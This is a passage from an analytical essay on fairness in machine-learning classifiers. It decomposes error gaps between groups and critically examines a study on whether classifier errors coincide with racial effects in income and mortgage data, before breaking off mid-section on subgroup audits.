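Suppose that 70% of a group of similar applicants repay their loans. The optimal prediction is "yes", so the noise is 30%. If eight out of ten training sets produce a classifier that predicts "yes", the bias is zero and the variance is 20%. The average error is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%. This is less than 30% + 20% because a classifier that departs from the optimal prediction is sometimes right by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the noise by a weight, here 0.6, which gives 18% + 20% = 38%. When the main prediction is wrong, variance reduces the error because the classifiers that depart from it give the better answer.

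Averaged over each group with these weights, the components add up:

Group error = N + B + V

Error gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|,

where N, B and V are the noise, bias and variance terms and the subscripts stand for the two groups. The same split works for false positive and false negative rates.

The optimal classifier has no bias or variance, so its error gap equals the difference in noise between the groups. If the noise differs, equalizing the groups' expected errors requires either more information about people or a classifier with more bias or variance than the optimal one. In the reoffending example, the noise is 30% in one group and 24% in the other, and the attempts to equalize false positives all made the classifier worse.

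Each component calls for a different remedy.

| Component | Typical cause of a difference between groups | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The inputs predict the outcome less well for one group | Measure more variables |
| Bias | The model is too simple for the pattern in one group | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | The training data contain few members of one group | Collect more cases |

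Telling the components apart is harder than defining them. Researchers can estimate variance by retraining the classifier on resampled data, but estimates of noise depend on assumptions about the data. Chen and colleagues also track how each group's error falls as the training set grows. They fit the curve

error = αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training cases and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. That remainder consists of noise and any bias that more data wouldn't remove.

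### What more data can fix

Chen and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the Adult income data without using sex as an input. Its error rate was 8.5 ± 6.9 percentage points higher for men than for women. By one estimation method, noise was 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, so much of the gap may be irreducible. Women's incomes were easier to predict because only about 10% of women earned over $50,000, compared with 30% of men. The causal analysis of these data mentioned earlier attributes most of that income gap to a direct effect of sex, so women were the disadvantaged group even though the classifier was wrong about them less often.

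The gap in false negatives was in the opposite direction, with the classifier missing 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people shrank this gap by 40%. With unlimited data, the fitted curves predict remaining gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and 8 in false positives.

The gap between women and men was also larger in the occupations where the classifier missed fewer high earners. Among executives and managers, the false negative rate was 41% for women and 16% for men. In all other occupations, it was 54% for women and 46% for men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables explain male managers' pay better than female managers' pay, and that more detailed job categories might help.

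In a second experiment, the researchers predicted deaths in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. Base rates did not explain all the differences in error. Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%), but the classifier's error rates for them were very different. Among cancer patients, error ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other". More training data would not have helped much with these patients, so the researchers recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

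Book reviews gave the opposite result. Of 13,244 Goodreads reviews, only 18% were of books by women. A model that predicted the rating from the text had an average squared error of 0.36 for books by women and 0.22 for books by men. The fitted curves for the two groups levelled off at almost the same value, which suggests that noise was not the cause. When the researchers added reviews of books by women and kept the number for books by men fixed, the error for books by women fell well below the error for books by men.

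Variance also makes an error gap unreliable as a measurement, because the gap in one trained classifier may be partly due to which examples happened to be in its training set. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) typically trained 101 classifiers on resampled versions of the same data and calculated how often two of them agreed about a person, which they call self-consistency. It ranges from about 50%, when the classifiers split evenly, to 100%. With random forests and the COMPAS reoffending data, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 70%, and the classifiers split almost evenly on nearly a quarter.

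Cooper and colleagues then let the classifiers vote and gave no prediction for people on whom the classifiers disagreed too much. In most of the standard datasets, the differences in error between groups were close to zero. For COMPAS, the gap in false positives between White and non-White defendants was 2–3 points, much smaller than many earlier studies had reported, although individual classifiers varied widely. In mortgage records from New York, the false negative rate averaged 10.1% for Hispanic applicants and 9.4% for others even before voting. In Adult, one of two exceptions, the gap in false negatives between men and women averaged 6.3 points for single classifiers and was 4.1 or 5.8 points after voting, depending on the method.

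Cooper and colleagues report more false negatives for men (11.6%) than for women (5.3%), whereas Chen and colleagues found a higher rate for women. The results probably differ because Cooper and colleagues' figures are shares of all men and all women instead of shares of high earners, even though their paper gives the usual formula. Misclassifying 39% of the 30% of men with high incomes would produce the reported 11.6% of all men. If the figures for the other datasets use the same denominator, the gaps in the usual false positive and false negative rates could be larger than the reported ones.

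### Equal noise in the inputs

Groups can have different errors even when the inputs are equally reliable for both. Khani and Liang (2020) showed this in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* for linear regression, which predicts a number and has no cut-off. They assumed unlimited data and the same relationship between the true characteristics and the outcome in both groups.

In their example, a person's outcome exactly equals some true characteristic, such as knowledge of a subject. Its average is 1 in the larger group and 4 in the smaller group, which is half the size. The model sees only a measurement with random error, such as an exam score, and the error is equally large for everyone. Because an extreme score is partly luck, the best-fitting line pulls each prediction towards the overall average of 2:

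prediction = 6/11 + 8/11 × score.

The average prediction is therefore 1.27 for the larger group, which is too high, and 3.45 for the smaller group, which is too low. With a perfect measurement, both averages would be correct.

When the model is given each person's group, it fits a separate line for each group, and the gap in average error falls to zero. But two people with the same knowledge now get predictions that differ by 1.8 solely because they belong to different groups, whereas before, group had no effect on the prediction.

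Khani and Liang tested this by adding noise to data on US communities' crime rates, law students' grades and secondary pupils' grades. When the model didn't use group membership, noise widened the gap in average over- or underprediction in every comparison except the one between male and female law students, whose average characteristics were similar. More data would not remove such gaps. Khani and Liang suggest measuring the same characteristic several times to estimate the noise and correct for it.

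### Thin credit files

Credit scores rely on data that are noisier for some groups. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked credit records for 50 million US consumers to data on their homes, mortgages and backgrounds. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted whether mortgage applicants would default. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so they checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, within two years.

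The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random person who repays gets a better score than a random person who defaults. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the lowest-income quarter of applicants than for the rest. The credit bureau had only estimates of income, and the researchers inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, so some people are probably in the wrong category.

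To find the cause, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 variables. The gap barely narrowed when they trained a separate model for each group or gave minority or low-income applicants more weight, so the scoring method was probably not the main problem. Differences in credit files, such as few loans, a short history or past defaults, accounted for about half of the gap. The rest was mostly among people with no recorded defaults. Lenders may report missed payments less consistently for some groups, or defaults may be inherently harder to predict for them. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI explains that one or two blemishes on an otherwise nearly empty file are especially hard to interpret.

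Noisy credit data can keep people from getting loans even if the lender treats everyone with the same expected risk alike. Suppose half of a group's members repay 95% of the time and the other half 75%, and a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment. If credit files show which half an applicant belongs to, the lender approves the half with the higher repayment rate. Otherwise, it estimates an 85% chance for everyone and approves nobody. In Blattner and Nelson's model of mortgage lending, the random error in credit scores is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Making the scores equally precise would reduce the difference in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders should have approved on efficiency grounds.

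The noise may result from earlier discrimination. People who can't get loans don't build a credit history, and their thin files make the next lender less likely to approve them. This could be an indirect effect of race, but an auditor who compares applicants with the same file would not count it as a direct one.

### Comparing groups after matching them

The reweighting method of Pfohl and colleagues lets an auditor check whether a known difference between the groups explains an error gap. To work out what to match between the groups, they considered the best possible classifier under six causal structures. In three, the inputs affect the outcome, as diet affects the risk of heart disease, and in the other three, the outcome affects the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms.

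| Structure | How the groups differ | Matching that removes the gap: attribute-blind classifier | Matching that removes the gap: attribute-aware classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Different inputs, same outcomes for the same inputs | Inputs or scores | Inputs or scores |
| Outcome shift | Same mix of inputs, different outcomes for the same inputs | None of these | Scores |
| Both of the above | Different inputs, and different outcomes for the same inputs | None of these | Scores |
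| Label shift | Different base rates, same inputs for the same outcome | Outcomes | Scores |
| Presentation shift | Same base rate, different inputs for the same outcome | None of these | Scores |
| Both of the above | Different base rates, and different inputs for the same outcome | None of these | Scores |

Without matching, none of the structures guarantees equal accuracy or precision, and of those mentioned earlier, only label shift guarantees equalized odds for an attribute-blind classifier. Calibration between groups is more stable. The best attribute-aware classifier satisfies it under all six structures, but the best attribute-blind classifier satisfies it only under covariate shift.

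The reoffending example is a case of covariate shift. To match the groups, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population until it resembles one of them. Each person's weight is the probability that someone with the same characteristics belongs to that group:

weight = P(group | V),

where V is whatever the auditor wants to match: inputs, outcomes or scores. The auditor then subtracts the weighted population's result from the group's own result.

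Of the 1,300 low-risk people in the example, 800 belong to group 2, so each low-risk person gets a weight of 800/1,300, or 0.62. Each high-risk person gets a weight of 200/700, or 0.29. The weighted population then has the same four-to-one mix of low-risk to high-risk people as group 2. Its false positive rate falls from 21% to 11%, which equals group 2's rate, so the difference in risk explains the whole discrepancy. Because the weights never exceed 1, they avoid a common problem with dividing by such probabilities, which can let a few unusual people dominate the result.

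Pfohl and colleagues first checked the theory on simulated data, with 50,000 training records and 20,000 test records for each structure. Under label shift, for example, the base rates were 50% and 10%. The results generally agreed with the table. Knowing a person's group improved the predictions in every case except covariate shift and one where the inputs almost completely revealed the group.

They then used Californian census records from 2013 to 2018. The first task was to predict whether each of about 950,000 people earned more than $50,000. The base rate ranged from 20% for Hispanic people to 50% for White people. Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs improved the predictions only slightly, and differences in the other inputs, such as education and occupation, explained much of the variation in performance. The second task was to predict whether each of about 730,000 people with incomes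 below $30,000 had public health insurance. The base rate was 29% for Asian people and 51% for Black people. Here, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in performance generally remained after matching on the other inputs.

In the insurance result, people with the same recorded characteristics but different racial or ethnic backgrounds had different chances of being insured. This could be an effect of race, but so could an unrecorded difference such as local access to insurance be the cause. Pfohl and colleagues do not treat group membership as a cause in their diagrams, and attribute such differences to unobserved factors that vary between groups. The income result does not rule out an effect of race either, because matching people on education and occupation removes any effect race has through them.

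Matching can also hide a bad classifier. If the classifier that predicts reoffending flagged all the low-risk people and none of the high-risk ones, the gap would still disappear after matching on risk. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the weighted results alongside the ordinary ones. If selection is biased so that both the outcome and the group affect who appears in the data, even the best attribute-aware classifier may be calibrated differently for each group when applied to the whole population.

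### Unequal error as a harm in itself

One reply to these explanations is that errors harm people whatever their cause. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* says the principle behind equal error rates is that if a classifier is wrong more often about one group, that group's members are treated worse or better than others. When a court relies on predictions of reoffending, a false positive can mean a harsher penalty. In the example above, a member of group 1 who would not reoffend is three times as likely to be flagged as someone in group 2 who would not. In 2019, Idaho legislators proposed requiring equal error rates for tools that assess defendants before trial, but the bill did not pass.

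The reply is right that unequal error can be a serious harm, but that doesn't mean equal error rates should be the goal. The mortgage estimates suggest that reducing unequal error could help many people. Some methods equalize errors by randomly changing predictions, which Chen and colleagues consider unethical when doctors use those predictions to judge how ill patients are. They recommend spending money on better data instead, which can lower error for the worse-off group without raising it for the other. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that designers should judge a policy by its consequences for people, not by whether it meets a formal criterion.

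A decision-maker can also add noise deliberately by leaving out informative inputs. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse loans to minority applicants without using race. It estimates risk from neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If White and minority residents of each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated for both groups, yet the bank turns away creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. An auditor who took the bank's choice of inputs for granted would count these rejections as irreducible error.

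## The study that found coincidence: income and mortgage data

Kohankhaki and colleagues claim that error and effect coincide, based on one experiment with income data and two with mortgage data. In each, they estimated how much race directly affected every person's recorded outcome, sorted people into four subgroups by that estimate, and compared a classifier's accuracy across the subgroups. In all three experiments, accuracy was lowest in the subgroup with the largest effects in favour of White or non-Asian people.

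### The records and the assumed diagram

The income data are the Adult census records, and the outcome is an income above $50,000. The mortgage data come from Kaggle's *HDMA Washington State Home Loans, 2016*, a public file of 466,566 records that lenders reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The outcome is whether the lender accepted the application. One mortgage experiment compares White with non-White applicants, and the other Asian with non-Asian applicants. Both use the same file, so they are not independent tests.

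Kohankhaki and colleagues assumed the following causal diagram.

| | Adult | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Age, sex, marital status | Property type, owner occupancy, sex, loan type |
| Mediators | Education, type of employer, occupation, capital gains and losses, weekly hours | Loan amount, income |

Some of these choices are debatable, such as treating loan type as a confounder. *Residential Mortgage Lending in 2016* (Bhutta, Laufer and Ringo, 2017) reports that 69% of Black home buyers with mortgages that year had government-backed loans, compared with about 35% of non-Hispanic White buyers and 16% of Asian buyers. If race influences which type of loan people get, loan type is a mediator. Reclassifying it would mainly move part of the gap from the spurious effect to the indirect effect, because the direct effect holds both confounders and mediators fixed.

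The mortgage records also include outcomes other than acceptance and rejection. Of the nearly 14 million applications that US lenders reported in 2016, about 2.4 million ended because the applicant withdrew or never completed the paperwork. Lenders also reported 2.2 million loans they had bought from other institutions. Kohankhaki and colleagues don't explain how they classified these records. If they counted withdrawals as rejections, for example, their estimates would include any racial difference in withdrawal rates.

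### Splitting the racial gap

They first split the raw gap in each experiment into direct, indirect and spurious effects. A positive number means an advantage for White people in the first two rows and for non-Asian people in the third.

| Experiment | Raw gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10.4 points | 1.5 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Mortgages, White and non-White | 4.1 points | 5.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
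| Mortgages, Asian and non-Asian | 0.5 points | 3.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Most of the income gap is spurious under this diagram, meaning it comes from differences in age, sex and marital status. In the mortgage data, the direct effect is larger than the raw gap. Asian and non-Asian applicants had almost the same acceptance rate, so an auditor who checked only demographic parity would have seen almost no difference. But the estimates suggest that Asian applicants would have been accepted more often than others if lenders had treated similar applicants alike.

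The average direct effects do not depend much on the estimation method. The study's supplement uses three methods to estimate a related measure, averaged over the whole population. The estimates range from 0.6 to 1.7 points for Adult, 5.9 to 6.5 for the White and non-White comparison, and 4.1 to 4.8 for the Asian comparison.

### How a causal forest works

To find out whose outcomes race affected most, Kohankhaki and colleagues used a generalized form of the causal forest, a method from *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*. Each tree in a causal forest divides people by questions that separate those whom race affects differently, whereas an ordinary decision tree uses questions that separate people with different outcomes.

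Suppose that White applicants have an acceptance rate 6 points higher than non-White applicants. If the difference is 11 points among people with low incomes and 1 point among people with high incomes, income is a useful question. If the difference is 6 points for both houses and flats, property type is not. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the records.
2. Find the question that makes the estimated effects on its two sides differ most, and split the sample there.
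3. Split each part again in the same way, until the tree ends in small sets of similar people, called leaves.
4. In each leaf, subtract one group's average outcome from the other's.
5. Grow many trees from different samples, and average their estimates for each person.

The estimate in a leaf L is

effect in L = (average outcome of White people in L) − (average outcome of non-White people in L).

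If a leaf contains eight White applicants, six of whom were accepted, and four non-White applicants, two of whom were accepted, the estimate is 75% − 50% = 25 percentage points. A single leaf is too small to trust, so the forest averages many trees. This is like comparing each person with their nearest neighbours, except that the data determine which characteristics make people "near".

The subtraction gives a causal effect only if unconfoundedness and positivity hold within each leaf. Because step 2 favours large differences, it can also pick out differences due to chance. "Honest" trees guard against this by using some records to choose the splits and others to estimate the effects. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials to Estimate Heterogeneous Treatment* (2023) notes that honesty requires large samples, and cites simulations of a randomized trial in which forests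 without honesty performed better.

Researchers can't check estimated effects on held-out records the way they check a classifier's errors, because each record includes only one of the person's potential outcomes.

### The four subgroups

Kohankhaki and colleagues divided people into four subgroups using cut-offs they chose after looking at the distribution of estimated direct effects. Members of a subgroup therefore have similar estimated effects, but not necessarily similar characteristics. The cut-offs are in percentage points, and a positive raw gap again favours White or non-Asian people.

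| Subgroup | Adult: direct effect | Adult: raw gap | Mortgages: direct effect | White and non-White: raw gap | Asian and non-Asian: raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below −1 | 4 | Below −0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | 9 | −0.5 to 2.5 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 12 | 2.5 to 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | Above 5 | 10 | Above 7 | 10 | 8 |

In the mortgage data, subgroup 4 also has the largest raw gap. In Adult, the raw gap is largest in subgroup 3, and it is 9 points in subgroup 2, where the estimated direct effect is close to zero. Subgroup 1 has a raw gap in favour of White people even though the estimated effect favours non-White people. These results are consistent with the estimates because a raw gap also includes indirect and spurious effects, while "most affected" here refers to the direct effect alone.

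Subgroup 4 in Adult consists largely of well-educated professionals. Half of its White members have a bachelor's degree, and 40% are executives or managers. Among its non-White members, 38% have a bachelor's degree and 49% work in professional specialties. In both mortgage experiments, most applications in subgroup 4 are for refinancing, whereas most in subgroup 3 are for buying a home.

Kohankhaki and colleagues' figures show some differences besides race within subgroups, although their paper describes the people in each subgroup as otherwise alike. In subgroup 2 of the White and non-White experiment, for example, 64% of White applicants and 50% of non-White applicants wanted to refinance. The diagram leaves out the purpose of the loan, although lenders reject some kinds of application much more often than others.

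*Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* warns that researchers who search for extreme effects may report differences that are purely due to chance, which is why clinical trial protocols must name their subgroups in advance. Subgroup 4 was chosen by its estimated effects, so it probably includes some people whose outcomes were affected by race and others whose estimates happened to be too high.

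### Where the classifier makes mistakes

Kohankhaki and colleagues then trained an XGBoost classifier, which combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They used 80% of the records for training and the rest for testing, and kept the proportions of the four subgroups the same in both sets.

| Experiment | Subgroup | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
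| Adult | All | 87% | 77% | 66% |
| | 1 | 77% | 76% | 61% |
| | 2 | 93% | 78% | 63% |
| | 3 | 87% | 78% | 66% |
| | 4 | 74% | 76% | 71% |
| Mortgages, White and non-White | All | 76% | 78% | 95% |
| | 1 | 77% | 77% | 99% |
| | 2 | 81% | 82% | 99% |
| | 3 | 82% | 83% | 99% |
| | 4 | 68% | 69% | 89% |
| Mortgages, Asian and non-Asian | All | 77% | 78% | 96% |
| | 1 | 77% | 78% | 99% |
| | 2 | 81% | 82% | 99% |
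| | 3 | 77% | 79% | 96% |
| | 4 | 67% | 68% | 86% |

Subgroup 4 has the lowest accuracy in all three experiments, at 74%, 68% and 67%. The reported margins of error for accuracy are below one percentage point, so chance variation in the test results is unlikely to explain this. In the mortgage data, subgroup 4 also has the lowest precision and recall.

In Adult, however, the classifier correctly identifies a larger share of high earners in subgroup 4 than in any other subgroup, and its precision there is the same as in subgroup 1. An auditor concerned about missed high earners would start with subgroup 1. Errors also do not rise steadily with the size of the effect. Among White and non-White mortgage applicants, accuracy is highest in subgroup 3, which has the second-largest effects.

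Kohankhaki and colleagues also compared performance between racial groups within each subgroup. About 70% of the gaps favoured White or non-Asian people. When the data was not divided into subgroups, no gap exceeded 7 points.

| Experiment | Subgroup with the largest gaps | Accuracy gap | Precision gap | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1 | 29 points | 50 points | 27 points |
| Mortgages, White and non-White | 4 | 6 points | 6 points | 9 points |
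| Mortgages, Asian and non-Asian | 4 | 4 points | 5 points | 8 points |

In the mortgage data, the largest error gaps coincide with the largest effects. In the Adult income data, the largest error gaps are in the subgroup where the estimated effect of race is reversed. There, the classifier misses more high earners among non-White people, and being non-White appears to raise income slightly.

The researchers see the gaps as signs of bias in the classifier, but they estimated race's effect on recorded incomes and lenders' decisions, not on the classifier's predictions. They do not say in the paper or its supplement whether race was one of the classifier's inputs. If it was not, race has no direct effect on the prediction in any subgroup, including subgroup 4.

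The answer would also determine which of the two limits on error applies, though neither restricts the error much for effects of this size. If two groups are equally large and the effect is 10 points, the best attribute-aware classifier can have any error up to 45%, and an attribute-blind one can have any error of 5% or more. The errors in subgroup 4, between 26% and 33%, are within both limits, so the theory allows the coincidence but does not require it.

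### What the base rates explain

Effects and errors can both peak where outcomes are close to 50–50, so the base rate in each subgroup matters. Kohankhaki and colleagues do not publish these rates, but their accuracy (A), precision (P) and recall (R) imply them. If the base rate is b, the classifier misses a share b(1 − R) of the subgroup. It correctly labels a share bR as positive, and for each of these it wrongly labels (1 − P)/P others as positive. The two kinds of mistake add up to the total error:

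1 − A = b(1 − R) + bR(1 − P)/P,

which gives

b = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P].

In subgroup 4 of Adult, for example, the classifier makes 0.29 + 0.22 = 0.51 mistakes for every high earner. Its error rate there is 26%, so high earners make up 0.26/0.51, or about 51%, of the subgroup. The same calculation gives the other rates.

| Subgroup | Adult: high earners | White and non-White mortgages: accepted | Asian and non-Asian mortgages: accepted |
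|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24% | 75% | 74% |
| 1 | 39% | 75% | 80% |
| 2 | 13% | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | 25% | 85% | 78% |
| 4 | 51% | 63% | 61% |

These figures are estimates from rounded averages, not results that the researchers reported. Rounding could move the Adult figures by about 2 points and the mortgage figures for subgroup 4 by about 3. The other mortgage figures could move by up to 7 points because recall for those subgroups is so close to 100%. Subgroup 4 has the base rate closest to 50% regardless of rounding.

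The base rates also predict the order of the other subgroups. In each experiment, the closer the base rate is to 50%, the lower the accuracy, apart from one tie. Ranking the subgroups by estimated effect correctly places only the one with the lowest accuracy.

Two comparisons come close to holding the acceptance rate fixed. Among White and non-White applicants, subgroups 2 and 3 have nearly the same acceptance rate. Subgroup 3 has larger effects, but its accuracy is one point higher. In the Asian experiment, subgroups 1 and 3 have similar acceptance rates and the same accuracy, although their estimated effects have opposite signs. No subgroup has both effects as large as subgroup 4's and an acceptance rate far from 50%, so we can't tell from the data whether the largest effects would raise error by themselves.

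A simple benchmark is to predict the more common outcome for everyone in a subgroup. In Adult, this would be wrong for about 49% of subgroup 4 and 13% of subgroup 2. The classifier avoids 42% to 47% of these mistakes in every subgroup, and does no worse in subgroup 4 than elsewhere. For mortgages, the classifier is hardly more accurate than predicting that every application is accepted, except in subgroup 4, where its accuracy is about 5 or 6 percentage points higher. Its low accuracy in subgroup 4 therefore mostly reflects how many applications lenders rejected.

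Race itself could explain only a small part of why the acceptance rate in subgroup 4 was so close to 50%. If 63% of all its applicants were successful and the raw racial gap was 10 points, the rate for White applicants was at most 73%, still well below the rates of over 80% in subgroups 2 and 3. So lenders rejected unusually many White applicants in subgroup 4 as well.

Chance errors in the forest could produce the same pattern. In a leaf with 20 White and 20 non-White applicants whom lenders treat identically, the two acceptance rates will typically differ by about 16 points by chance if lenders accept half of such applicants, and by about 9 points if they accept 90%. Averaging trees reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it, so extreme estimates in both directions should be more common where the base rate is near 50%. In Adult, subgroups 1 and 4 have the base rates nearest 50%, and they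 contain the most negative and the most positive estimates.

### How many people the results describe

The paper doesn't give the number of people in each subgroup, but its percentages narrow down the possibilities. Among non-White people in subgroup 1 of Adult, 57.7% had been to college, 53.8% worked in craft and repair jobs, and 1.9% worked in the rarest occupation. These percentages match 30, 28 and 1 out of 52. In subgroup 4, the corresponding figures include 37.7%, 49.1% and 1.9%, which match 20, 26 and 1 out of 53. Larger totals, such as 104 and 106, would also fit, but 52 and 53 are the smallest that do.

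If the subgroups are that small and the percentages describe the full data, the test set had only about ten non-White people from subgroup 1. Around four of them would be high earners, so a single mistake would change their recall by 25 points, close to the reported recall gap of 27 points. If the test set alone had 52 such people, about 20 would be high earners, and their recall would typically vary by about 11 points by chance. Either way, the largest racial performance gaps in the study may be based on very few people.

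The accuracy of a whole subgroup is more reliable because it includes White people, who make up about 85% of the Adult dataset. But this also means that the low accuracy in subgroup 4 probably reflects errors mostly on White people, who, according to the estimates, gain from the disparity.

### What the mortgage records leave out

The 2016 mortgage records don't include applicants' credit scores, debt payments relative to income, or loan size relative to home value, all of which lenders use. If non-White applicants have lower credit scores on average, partly because of earlier discrimination, the forest's estimate of the direct effect of race will include rejections for low scores.

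In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used confidential records for 2018 and 2019 that contained these variables. With over 9 million applications, they calculated how much more often lenders rejected minority applicants than White applicants, adding the missing information to the calculation step by step.

| Characteristics held fixed | Black applicants | Asian applicants | Hispanic applicants |
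|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 points | 1.2 points | 3.3 points |
| Those in the records before 2018 | 8.4 points | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Also credit score | 5.0 points | 3.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Also debt and loan-to-value ratios | 3.2 points | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Also the lender | 2.7 points | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |

Adding the credit score and the two ratios reduces the gap for Black applicants by over 60% and the gap for Asian applicants by about 30%. If the direct effect of 5.5 points in the Washington records shrank by similar proportions, about 2 to 4 points would remain. This estimate is rough, because the years, places and comparison groups differ.

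The missing variables also make rejections harder to predict. The characteristics in the older records explain 13% of the variation in lenders' decisions, compared with 37% once the credit score and the two ratios are included. Leaving out these three variables can therefore inflate both the estimated effect and the classifier's error. If credit problems matter more in subgroup 4 than elsewhere, this alone could make the largest effect and the highest error coincide there.

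Even the fuller records are incomplete. Most lenders run applications through automated systems that recommend approval or rejection without using race. These systems recommended approval 1.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for White applicants with the same recorded characteristics, so they must have picked up differences in risk missing from the records, such as savings. For applications that went through these systems, Bhutta and colleagues found remaining gaps of 2.0 points for Black, 1.4 for Asian and 0.9 for Hispanic applicants when they also held the recommendation fixed.

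The gaps were also largest at lenders that were strict with White applicants and close to zero at the least strict lenders. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that unrecorded risk explains at least part of the remaining gap. In the journal version, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) again estimate that gap at 1 to 2 points.

Other researchers find more discrimination. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* summarizes research in which lenders who met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable non-minority applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. It estimates that discrimination kept between 0.74 and 1.3 million minority applicants from getting a loan from 2009 to 2015. Bhutta and colleagues object that a later version of this research doesn't account for credit scores. They also mention a study from the early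 1990s that used detailed credit information and found gaps of about 8 points, and they attribute the decline since then to better compliance with the law.

Their own results are also consistent with unequal treatment. Lenders often justified the unexplained rejections by citing incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. In a survey of people who got a mortgage, Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of delays. Poor service could leave an application incomplete and so lead to a rejection unrelated to risk.

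### The case for the study's conclusion

Kohankhaki and colleagues acknowledge that their causal diagram may be too simple, that they examined only one sensitive attribute at a time, and that their datasets may not represent the wider population. They recommend studying combinations of attributes and testing other ways to construct the diagram. These limitations concern the estimated effects more than the link between effects and errors.

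The mortgage results are the strongest evidence for that link. Subgroup 4 had the largest estimated effects, raw gaps and recall gaps, and the lowest accuracy. Among applicants whom lenders had accepted, the classifier wrongly predicted rejection more often for non-White and Asian people. Whatever the reason that errors and effects coincided, an auditor who started with the errors would have found subgroup 4, which a comparison of the racial groups as a whole would have missed.

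The better-documented mortgage records support part of this pattern. For Asian applicants, the raw gap is again small, but the gap among similar applicants is larger, and some of it remains after accounting for credit scores. The unexplained gaps are also larger where lenders' decisions are less predictable. Bhutta and colleagues report the gaps separately for applications that the automated systems did and did not recommend for approval.

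| Automated recommendation | Rejected by lenders | Black gap | Asian gap | Hispanic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 7% | 1.8 points | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Do not approve | 59% | 3.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |

A classifier would make far more mistakes in the second row, where the gaps are also larger. The gaps there are only 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as in the first row, whereas a constant effect in log-odds would make them almost four times as large. The second row also contains the applicants for whom unrecorded risk probably matters most. In these data, an auditor who relied on errors would find the applications with the larger gaps but would greatly overestimate the difference between the two rows, and couldn't tell how much of either gap is due to race.

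## Whether searches by error and searches by influence find the same subgroups

Kohankhaki and colleagues started from estimated effects and then looked at the errors. Auditors more often start from the errors, using a program to find the subgroups where a classifier makes the most mistakes. Other programs search for subgroups in which some characteristic has an unusually large influence. If errors and effects generally coincide, both kinds of search should find mostly the same people.

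### Why auditors have to search

A classifier can look fair on each sensitive attribute and still be extremely unfair on their combinations. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts all Black men and White women and rejects all Black women and White men. If the four combinations are equally common, it accepts 50% of each sex and 50% of each race. If the true outcome is also unrelated to race and sex, the false positive rate is 50% for each sex and each race, but either 0% or 100% for each combination.

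In this research, a subgroup is usually a combination of sensitive attributes, such as Black women. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the subgroup with the worst fairness violation can be as hard as a learning problem for which no method is both fast and always reliable. Auditors therefore use shortcuts that may miss the worst subgroup.

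They also have to limit which subgroups count. Any imperfect classifier has a 100% error rate on the set of people it misclassifies, but that set is useless for an audit. Kearns and colleagues consider only subgroups that a simple rule can describe, and they score each one by size as well as by error:

score = (share of all people who are in the subgroup and have a negative outcome) × |false positive rate in the subgroup − overall false positive rate|.

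*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such hidden unfairness occurs in practice, using four datasets on crime in US communities, law students, school pupils and incomes (the Adult dataset). In all but the law school data, training a classifier to equalize false positive rates across the groups defined by each attribute separately left much more subgroup unfairness than training it to equalize them across combinations of attributes. In the crime data, an ordinary classifier's worst subgroup had an unfairness score of 0.026, equivalent to a 26-point gap in the false positive rate for a tenth of the population. Training on the combinations reduced the score to below 0.005 but raised the overall error from 12% to 16%.

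The ordinary classifier wrongly predicted high crime more often in communities with many White and few Black residents than in mostly Black ones. An auditor who equated false alarms with racial disadvantage would have concluded that the mostly White communities were disadvantaged.

### Searching by error

Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), in *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*, describe a search that doesn't require the auditor to name any sensitive attributes in advance. It works as follows:

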